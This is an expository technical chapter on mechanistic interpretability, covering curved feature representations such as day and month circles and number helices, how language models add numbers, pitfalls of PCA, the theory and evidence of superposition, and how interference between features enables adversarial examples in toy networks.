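A hidden state holds many features at once, so the day circle can only be one term in a sum. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the general model an *additive mixture of manifolds*:

h = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s,

where each m is a point on a different manifold, and its position there gives the feature's value. This is the sum of straight and curved terms that Mackey and colleagues use, except that a single direction now counts as a manifold too, a ray from the origin. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the strong linear representation hypothesis.

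Each manifold lies in a flat subspace whose dimension is the manifold's ambient dimension. When these dimensions add up to more than the size of the hidden state, the subspaces have to overlap. A thousand curves that take up six dimensions each would need 6,000 dimensions to avoid overlap, but the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096.

In layer 19 of that model, Bhalla and colleagues found that colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other coordinate, so its intrinsic dimension is two. They also found curved arrangements for age and temperature. They do not claim that real hidden states fit the manifold model exactly, and they acknowledge that calling the shapes manifolds is partly a hope. The true shapes may have corners, gaps or thickness that the mathematical definition excludes.

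### Why these shapes arise

One route to a curve starts from similarity. Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own unit vector, that nearby values have nearby vectors, and that over short distances the cosine between two vectors is a decreasing function g of the squared distance δ² between the values. The squared length of the step between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos, so for a small step

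squared length = 2 − 2g(δ²) ≈ −2g′(0) δ².

Each small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step in the feature. Adding up the steps gives the paper's theorem that distance along the curve is proportional to distance between the feature's values, though straight-line distance through hidden space need not be.

They tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, estimating distance along the curve by adding up the steps between neighbouring points. The years came out in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart to fit an even scale. When they instead measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when GPT-2 was released, the fit reached a correlation of 0.99. On that scale the step from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. They chose this scale after the even one had failed, which makes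 the fit less impressive, though a model trained on recent text could plausibly separate recent years more finely.

The theorem starts from a pattern of similarity and does not explain where the pattern comes from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words occur near each other. They work with word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. Training makes the dot product of two word vectors approximate

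M_ij ≈ log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)],

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur close together and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. For months, M_ij depends almost entirely on how many months apart i and j are. Each row of the matrix is then the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves, because a shift turns a wave of one frequency into another wave of the same frequency. The eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, are the coordinates of the words. The result is the formula with harmonics given above, now derived from counts of words.

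The amplitudes follow as well. If the values of M fall off exponentially with the time between two months, the amplitude of each harmonic is

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ sets how slowly they fall off. The slow waves are the largest, so the first two components show a circle and the later ones add ripples. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve with slightly different frequencies. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of a language model.

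The circle remained even when they deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are associated with particular seasons, and a handful of them is enough to recover the order of the months. Number words could not do this because they are not associated with a season. The circle therefore reflects the whole vocabulary and does not depend on texts that list the months.

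*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. For example, musical chords have a symmetry under transposition and inversion, and the paper uses it to derive the circle of fifths found in learned chord embeddings. A full theory of transformers would also have to account for context. "May" can be a month or a verb, and Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt makes clear which is meant, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

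Their theory explains why a linear probe can read years, or latitude and longitude, from a curve or a curved sheet: a sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line. Their bound on the probe's error shrinks as the probe gets access to more harmonics. An accurate linear probe for the year is therefore no evidence that the year is stored along one direction.

### Does the model compute with the shape?

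If word statistics alone produce a circle, it may be there even if no mechanism uses it. Arithmetic is the best-studied test of whether a mechanism does. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the hidden state at a number a with a weighted sum of nine terms: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line plus one circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix. The circle of period 10 tracks the last digit, and period 2 separates odd from even.

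They then ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, and replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix's fitted state for the right number. In the best layer this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the true hidden state, 6.1 for its first nine principal components and 3.1 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it can fit any data. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, which suggests that number representations contain structure the helix does not capture.

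According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the model adds numbers by adding angles, as on a clock face. Attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, where MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b. Later layers turn this helix into the answer. Combining two angles requires products, as in cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model computes them.

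*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses a clock for months and weekdays, which seem even better suited to one because they are cyclic. The test used questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and a method called distributed alignment search. This method learns directions in the hidden state such that swapping the coordinates along them between two prompts changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could swap the starting month or the number of months separately with over 95% success. Just after that MLP, success for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer instead. The addition therefore happens in that one MLP, but they could not find a circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

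Their next experiments showed that the subspace instead held the sum before it wrapped around to a month. When they copied the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that 14 wraps around to. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Copying from month questions into addition prompts gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too large as correct, and never gave a month. The strongest evidence was that questions whose answer is March gave 3 or 15 depending on the sum, because a rotation around a twelve-month circle would already have merged the two.

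Feucht and colleagues traced the sum to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, close to the helix's periods, and each group writes to the plane of its own period. For questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the neurons use one of their two reading vectors to read the starting value and the other to read the number to add. A gated neuron multiplies its two readings, so these neurons could supply the products that Kantamneni and Tegmark were looking for.

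The results are compatible because the experiments intervened at different places. Engels and colleagues changed the day at its own token and showed that the circle there identifies the day. Feucht and colleagues looked at the last token, where the model adds, and found other circles, which represent decimal numbers. This model does not add months by rotating the month circle. How it converts 14 into February is still unknown, and other models may work differently.

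### Waves that come from the analysis

Many of these curves first appeared in plots of principal components, which can mislead. PCA produces waves and horseshoes from almost any data that vary smoothly along an ordered scale, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Shinn (2023) named these patterns *phantom oscillations*. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, use his work to warn neuroscientists that an intuitive pattern in such a plot may not reflect what is in the data.

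The cause is the same algebra that gives the month circle. If similarity depends only on how far apart two values are, the components are approximately sine waves, starting with the slowest. For values along a line, let φ go from 0 at one end to π at the other. The first component is then roughly cos φ and the second cos 2φ. Since cos 2φ = 2cos²φ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, the horseshoe. A random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus random noise, produces a similar curve. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) therefore relies on such a curve only where separate measurements agree with it.

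Phantom oscillations have a signature, which *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) sets out: every component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more of the variance. A closed loop has two components at the same frequency, one for the sine and one for the cosine. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows the difference in small networks, where plotting two components of equal frequency gives a circle and plotting two of unequal frequency gives other looping curves. This suggests several checks:

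| Check | Smooth variation along a line | A loop or a real period |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of the top components | All different, slowest first | A matching pair, or a strong fast wave |
| Distance between the first and last values, before any projection | Among the largest | For a loop, about the same as between neighbours |
| PCA of a random walk with as many points and dimensions | Looks the same | Looks different |
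| Swapping the proposed plane between inputs | May do nothing | Changes the answer as predicted, if the model uses it |

By this standard the helix's periods of 2, 5 and 10 are convincing, because smoothness alone does not favour fast waves. The period of 100 is less convincing because it is a single slow wave over the numbers 0 to 99, and any smooth representation would contain one. Kantamneni and Tegmark were also cautious about low frequencies. Their shuffled control cannot rule out smoothness as the explanation, since shuffling destroys the smoothness along with any real period.

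A matching pair doesn't prove that the model uses it either, because similarity that wraps around is enough to produce one. The points for the years do lie on a horseshoe, but that doesn't show that the model treats history as cyclical.

### One curve or many directions?

One could also describe the day circle as seven separate features, "Monday" to "Sunday", each with its own direction. Apollo Research's post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* objects that such a list leaves out the most interesting fact, that the days lie in order. Rebuilding the hidden space from the list alone, with nearly orthogonal vectors, would put every day roughly the same distance from every other, as in the last row of the table of distances. A later layer could still recognise Monday, but it could not get from each day to the next with a rotation in one plane.

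The hidden states for the seven days of the week can be described as points on a circle or as a list of seven vectors. If the list includes the angles between the vectors, both descriptions give the same hidden states. Sparse autoencoders often produce the second kind of description, with several latents that each cover part of a curve. The circle can also be described as two ordinary directions whose strengths x and y satisfy x² + y² = 1. Mackey and colleagues describe curved features this way, as directions whose strengths are strongly correlated.

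The descriptions can still give different positions for values in between. If a hidden state halfway between Monday and Tuesday is an equal blend of two separate features, it lies on the straight line between them, at 0.90 of the circle's radius, whereas a point on the curve lies at the full radius. Noise could easily hide a difference this small. The difference is larger for Monday and Thursday, where the blend lies at only 0.22 of the radius and the point halfway along the curve, between Tuesday and Wednesday, lies at the full radius. Steering experiments that follow the curve make use of this difference.

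The two views also differ on what a mechanism does. A rotation fitted on five days should also give the right answers for the other two if the mechanism applies one operation to the whole curve, but there is no reason to expect this if it treats each day separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a simpler check of this kind on the representation of numbers and found that numbers left out of the fit were still in the right places on the helix.

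## How more features than dimensions can share a hidden state

A language model probably needs many more features than its hidden state has dimensions. The directions used to write those features then have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up interference from others. This can still work if only a few features are active on any one input.

### Two conditions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, say that a set of features is in *superposition* when two conditions hold:

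1. The writing direction of each feature overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, meaning that their dot product is not zero.
2. A single decoder recovers every feature in the set from the hidden state, to within a stated tolerance.

A decoder is any function that estimates feature values from the hidden state. Its score for a feature is R², the share of the feature's variance that the estimates account for, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average. Superposition is *linear* if a linear decoder's R² meets the chosen tolerance, and *non-linear* if only some other decoder's does. A claim that a layer holds certain features in superposition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the decoder and the tolerance.

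A rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic, so polysemantic neurons are not evidence of either condition. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments on networks wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. Some neurons still became polysemantic, because the random starting weights happened to tie several features to the same neuron and training did not separate them.

### Two small examples

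Take two independent features that are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Their writing directions are +1 and −1. Estimate the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both estimates are correct unless both features are active. In that case h = 0, and the decoder reports neither. This happens with probability p², and each feature has variance p(1 − p), so

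R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 this is 0.99. The best linear decoder fitted by regression reaches only 1/2 for any p, because half the variance of h comes from the other feature. But a linear classifier that reports feature 1 whenever h is above 0.5 makes exactly the same mistakes as the ReLU decoder.

If we instead give the whole dimension to feature 1 and always guess the average for feature 2, the squared error is p(1 − p). Sharing gives a squared error of p² for each feature, or 2p² in total, so it is better only when p is below 1/3.

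The second example has three features in a plane, with unit writing directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −1/2. The decoder reads each feature along its own writing direction and applies a ReLU:

| Feature values | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
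| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The decoder recovers any single active feature exactly. It fails on the two middle rows, but a different decoder could recover those inputs. In the last row the hidden state is zero, so no decoder could tell that input from an empty one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to store amounts of red, green and blue. If at most two of the colours are present, the point in the plane determines both amounts, and a decoder can find them by checking which two directions the point lies between. If all three can be present, different mixtures can have the same hidden state, as do a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3).

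Small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were sparse (rarely active), the networks gave some a dimension each, arranged others in opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons, and dropped the rest.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

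The *Welch bound* states that among n unit vectors in d dimensions, at least one pair has a dot product whose size is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.0153, and for a million directions it is only 0.0156. The number of features a layer stores therefore matters much less than the number active at the same time.

The reading of an inactive feature should be zero. Suppose k other features are active with strength 1. If their overlaps with the reading direction have random signs, the errors partly cancel, and the interference is about √(k/d), as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, note. If all the overlaps have the same sign, the errors add up. In 4,096 dimensions, with every overlap at 0.0153, the two cases are:

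| Active features | Typical interference | If all errors add up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 15 |

Even the typical values become a problem when a layer has to read many features at once. Suppose the directions are random and a feature counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 50 active features, an inactive one exceeds this threshold about 3 times in a million, so 100,000 features produce about 0.3 false positives per hidden state. Increasing the number of active features to 100 raises this to about 70 false positives.

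### Direct readings and sparse recovery

Storing features as a sum of directions does not guarantee that a single dot product can recover each one. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how wide a layer must be for dot products to recover all n features to within a fixed error, for every combination of at most k active features. A width of about k² log n is enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary.

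The k² comes from the last column of the table. The total error can reach k times the largest overlap. Among n random directions, the largest overlap is around √(log n / d), so keeping the total error below a fixed tolerance requires d to be proportional to k² log n.

No choice of reading directions does much better. The proof uses the n-by-n matrix of dot products between every reading direction and every writing direction. Its diagonal entries are close to 1 and its rank is at most d, which is so low that some off-diagonal entry must be large. The same is true of the smaller matrix for any sizable subset of the features, so there are interfering pairs throughout, and some feature must have at least 2k others that interfere with it. At least k of these push its reading the same way, so an input that activates those k makes the error in the reading exceed the tolerance.

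*Sparse recovery* needs a width of only about k log(n/k), so doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the necessary width, whereas direct reading would need about four times as much. Of all the sets of feature values that would produce the given hidden state, the standard method chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. But this method solves for all the features together, while a neuron takes one dot product and applies a nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues prove that even with a bias and a ReLU added to each reading, the necessary width still grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features.

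The proof is consistent with the first example, where a ReLU helped a great deal, because the example averaged over random inputs and the proof covers the worst combination of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse both cases for the same ReLU decoder. When up to about d/log n features are active, chosen at random, the decoder almost always identifies them. It is guaranteed to identify every possible combination only when up to about √d are active.

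Li and colleagues find a similar average-case result for reading whether both features in each pair are active (their AND), with one threshold unit per pair. When few features are active, the required width is 2 to 16 times k log n, depending on the threshold and how success is defined. Bringing the average number of errors to zero takes twice the width needed to make almost every input error-free, because a few inputs produce many errors at once.

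### Reading and writing directions can be almost orthogonal

Low interference requires each feature's reading direction to be nearly orthogonal to the writing directions of the *other* features. It places surprisingly little restriction on the angle between a feature's own two directions. Garg and colleagues show this with a construction that starts from nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, c_n, a and b and sets

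wᵢ = cᵢ + λa and vᵢ = cᵢ + λb.

Then vᵢ·wᵢ is close to 1 and vᵢ·wⱼ is close to 0 for any other feature j, so vᵢ reads feature i with little interference from any other feature. But for λ = 3, the cosine between a feature's reading and writing directions is 0.1 (an angle of 84 degrees), while the cosine between any two features' writing directions is 0.9. Someone who looked only at these cosines would wrongly conclude that the features were nearly identical and that the reading directions were unrelated to them.

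The construction needs long vectors, because two vectors of length about one must nearly align to have a dot product near 1. Trained models don't necessarily look like this, but a milder version could arise wherever all the writing directions share a common component. Subtracting that component before comparing directions would remove the effect. A large angle between the direction that detects a feature and the direction that changes behaviour, such as the 83 degrees in Gemma 2 2B, therefore doesn't by itself show that the two directions belong to different features.

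### Features that occur together

The calculations so far treat features as independent, but in real text "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together. To study such correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Each word is a feature, so the true features are known.

Interference helped with some words. The networks barely recovered "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages its R² was above 0.5, and in 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words improved the estimate. The band members' surnames increase the output for "Beatles". When the surnames appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress most of this false signal. Tests on isolated features would therefore underestimate how well such a network represents the word.

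A network with 800 dimensions represented the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and another 4,073 in non-linear superposition, with an R² of 0.5 as the threshold. The months formed a circle. No two of their directions were orthogonal, but a linear decoder still recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

The space available affects which arrangement a network learns. Prieto and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than 6 dimensions the networks put all 12 features on a circle, with 6 to 10 they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 each feature had its own dimension. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours arrangements that follow the correlations, because they need smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires a direction of roughly unit length for each of the n features, so the squared lengths add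 up to about n, whereas keeping only the d directions along which the data vary most requires a total of d.

A circle or a map can also appear without such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, and showed it each pair only once. A linear probe could still read the cities' coordinates, with an R² of 0.98 on cities the probe was not trained on. Removing those coordinates cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, whereas removing everything else cut it only to 93%. The network learned the coordinates because the task requires them. Checking whether items occur together in the training data can help to explain a shape, although in a language model both correlations and the task may contribute.

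### Which features share a subspace

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. Unrelated features that rarely occur together may share them to save space (incidental interference), and related features may share them because their relationship matters (structural interference). To find the groups of features that share dimensions, they sum the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ over all features to get the *frame operator* F.

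In their example, rock, paper and scissors lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. F is then a diagonal matrix with entries 1.5, 1.5 and 2. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1.5 span the rock-paper-scissors plane, and the eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 lies along the heads-tails axis. Features in different eigenspaces are orthogonal, so they do not interfere. Reordering the features leaves F unchanged.

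Each feature also has a *fractional dimension*,

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes the feature itself. It is 2/3 for rock, paper and scissors and 1/2 for heads and tails, for a total of 3, the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks on 1,024 features each and found that the total was almost always close to the number of dimensions. They prove that when the two are exactly equal, every feature lies in a single eigenspace.

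The method needs the writing directions, which are unknown in a language model, and the full theory was confirmed only in toy networks. Two triangles in different planes would both have eigenvalue 1.5, so F alone would merge them into one four-dimensional group. The geometry also doesn't show which of the two reasons for sharing applies, since an opposite pair could be heads and tails or two unrelated features that never occur together.

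### Why computing costs more than storing

A layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. The standard test problem is to compute the AND of every pair of features. One neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), but 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how the pairs can share neurons. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1, and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of its inputs are active. To read "A and B", average the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each is connected to each feature with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons are then connected to both A and B, and with three active features the average reading is:

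| Active features | Correct value of "A and B" | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1.1 |
| A, C, D | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, D, E | 0 | 0.03 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer on nearly all such inputs while using one-fiftieth of the neurons. The middle reading rises by 0.1 with each additional active feature, so the method works only if the inputs are sparse.

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for n input features, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log n if each feature has its own axis, and roughly as √n if the features are in superposition. Both results describe growth at very large n. Shi and colleagues point out that the power of log n is eight, which gives about 25 billion neurons for a million features.

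Repeated computation creates a further problem, because each layer passes its reading errors on to the next. Even if a hyperplane separates the inputs with a feature from those without it, the margins can be so small that no MLP layer can make the AND of two such features linearly separable. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with error-correction layers, which push values close to 0 or 1 back towards 0 or 1. A network of width d can then imitate a circuit with about d^1.5 features per layer. If real models correct errors in this way, their output should have plateaus, where small edits to a hidden state have little effect. Earlier experiments on GPT-2 found such plateaus, which Hänni and colleagues consider weak evidence for error correction.

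The number of weights also limits how many features any construction can compute. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network design that must be able to compute any ordered list of N pairwise ANDs, given suitable weights. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to distinguish all the lists, about N log N. With a fixed number of d-by-d layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the total number of bits is proportional to d². So N can be at most about d²/log d, or 1.4 million for d = 4,096, up to a constant factor. By contrast, the number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially with d. Computing is more limited because it also needs weights that specify which inputs each output depends on.

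The bound applies even when only two inputs are active, and even if the network makes errors on a fixed share of the test inputs below one half. It assumes a fixed depth, fixed precision, outputs in a specified order and a design that can handle the whole family of lists. A single fixed function can need a much smaller network. The AND of *all* pairs is one such function, so the construction by Hänni and colleagues does not violate the bound. Adler and Shavit also give a design that comes close to the limit, with about √N log N neurons, by rounding away the errors after each stage. The network size it requires grows exponentially with the number of active features.

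Whether training finds such solutions seems to depend on the loss. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a small network learned half of its 100 features and ignored the rest when trained on squared error, but learned all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error.

### Consequences for probes and swaps

A linear probe can fail even when the feature is present. For independent features of equal variance, a bound from Shi and colleagues implies that the best linear regressions reach an average R² of at most d/n, which is 4% for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. Yet in the calculation above, with 50 active features, a simple threshold detected the same features almost without error. The R² is low because each feature is active on only 0.05% of inputs, so its variance is much smaller than that of the interference.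 Researchers probing for a rare feature should therefore report both R² and how well the probe separates inputs where the feature is active from those where it is inactive. If the linear classifier fails too, a nonlinear probe may still succeed, but a powerful probe may compute the feature itself rather than read it from the hidden state. A neuron that takes a single dot product also could not read a feature that only a nonlinear probe can detect.

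Conversely, a probe can succeed on a feature that the model never learned to compute. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of sparse inputs linearly readable. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on the network's training.

A subspace found for one feature will also contain parts of others. On average, a 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional hidden state contains 64/4,096, or 1.6%, of the squared length of an unrelated direction. If 100 unrelated features are active with strength 1, their parts in the subspace have a combined squared length of about 1.6, compared with 1 for the feature of interest. An interchange intervention on that subspace swaps these parts along with the feature of interest. Choosing pairs of inputs that agree on as many other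 features as possible reduces the problem. Swapping a random subspace of the same dimension estimates how much the unrelated features contribute to the effect.

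## Evidence that trained language models share dimensions

Superposition is possible, and it helps when features are rarely active. The evidence that trained language models use it is much stronger for some parts of the claim than for others. At the output layer, directions must overlap because there are far more tokens than dimensions. In the middle layers, features probably outnumber dimensions, but the evidence is indirect. The evidence that layers also compute with overlapping features comes mainly from toy models, although one 2026 experiment found signs of it in six language models.

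### Polysemantic neurons

The idea that a network spreads a concept over many units predates deep learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Hinton and others from 1986. Some thirty years later, researchers who inspected recurrent networks one neuron at a time found a few neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets or negation. Other neurons responded to several unrelated things, which superposition could explain.

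Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition because orthogonal features rotated away from the neuron axes also produce them, as do random starting weights. People are also poor judges of what a neuron responds to. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked for a common theme in the inputs with the highest activations and found one about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. Nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and random starting weights each contribute to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

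### Dictionaries with millions of latents

The usual argument for superposition in language models comes from sparse autoencoders. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on hidden states from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Some latents ended up dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens:

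| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic did not disclose the model's width. But the hidden states of language models have at most tens of thousands of dimensions, so the live latents in the largest dictionary outnumber the dimensions by a factor of hundreds. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, which is the kind of sparsity that superposition needs. Many latents had a clear meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or brain science, and changing a latent's activation could steer the model's output toward that meaning.

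The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and every latent in a large dictionary can be in use even if the model has no superposition. For example, a model might represent the time of the week as a single feature that runs around a circle in a plane. A dictionary with 100 latents could assign each one 3.6 degrees of the circle, or about an hour and forty minutes of the week. Each latent would then have a clear description, such as "early Tuesday afternoon", but the model would still have only one feature, in two dimensions.

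Combinations of features have a similar effect. Seventeen yes/no features on orthogonal axes can distinguish 131,072 items, and an SAE latent with a suitable threshold can respond to exactly one combination. A model could therefore distinguish more place names than it has dimensions, and an SAE could have a latent for each, even if the underlying features don't overlap.

SAE latents can look meaningful for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

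Templeton and colleagues also found that the rarer a concept was, the larger a dictionary had to be to include a latent that matched it. Superposition predicts this because a small dictionary has to leave out rare features, but so does splitting, because a larger dictionary can replace a broad latent with several narrow ones. The dictionaries make superposition in the middle layers plausible, but counting the features would require merging the latents that divide up a single feature, removing those the model does not use, and accounting for the up to 35% of the variance that the dictionaries missed.

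### Loss and width at the output layer

To make a prediction, a model compares its last hidden state with one stored vector per token. Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). At most 4,096 of those vectors can be mutually orthogonal, so some must overlap.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this overlap explains why wider models have a lower loss. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions is 1/m on average. If a layer represents nearly all of its features, with directions spread evenly through the space, and most of the loss comes from interference, then the loss should be proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width should halve it.

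Their toy networks followed this rule unless some features were far more common than others. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α) and α is large enough, the loss falls as a different power of the width, with an exponent close to 2(α − 1). Token frequencies have an α of about 1, so the 1/m rule should hold for them.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the loss of open models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent for the Chinchilla scaling results is 0.88 ± 0.06. At 0.91, doubling the width removes 47% of the width-dependent part of the loss, compared with the 50% predicted by the theory.

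This is good agreement for such a simple theory. But the analysis treats tokens as the features and measures overlap only in the output layer, so it provides little evidence about the middle of the network. Wider models also tend to have more layers and parameters, so a cause other than interference could produce a similar exponent. A stricter test would vary interference at a fixed width and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

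### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Superposition can make networks vulnerable to such changes. Usually only a few features are active, so their interference is small and a negative bias can suppress it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features that all push one reading the same way, until their total interference exceeds the bias. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed.

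Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack on a simple linear network. A matrix E turns the input x into the hidden state Ex, and the score of class c is w_c·Ex. A change δ to the input raises the score of class a relative to class b by (w_a − w_b)·Eδ. For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ is proportional to Eᵀ(w_a − w_b). In their trained networks, the inputs that are evidence for class c wrote to the hidden state approximately along w_c, so the attack changes those inputs in proportion to w_c·(w_a − w_b).

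If the class directions are orthogonal, only the evidence for a and b changes. The result is quite different for five classes in a plane, 72 degrees apart, when the attacker wants to turn b into its neighbour a:

| Class | Change with five classes in a plane | Change with orthogonal classes |
|---|---|---|
| a | +0.69 | +1 |
| b | −0.69 | −1 |
| a's other neighbour | +1.12 | 0 |
| b's other neighbour | −1.12 | 0 |
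| the class opposite | 0 | 0 |

The attack changes the evidence for two unrelated classes more than the evidence for a and b.

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks of this kind to identify the class with the most evidence, with up to 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Attacks found by gradient search had cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted attacks. Attacks designed for one network fooled another 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data made separately trained networks arrange their classes the same way. With one dimension per class, the networks learned orthogonal directions and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

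This last control is less decisive than it looks. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer, recomputed from the altered input. A network with a dimension for every class can compute the correct answer exactly, so no attack on it can succeed. The control therefore shows only that a shortage of dimensions creates the vulnerability in this task, where no other source of error exists.

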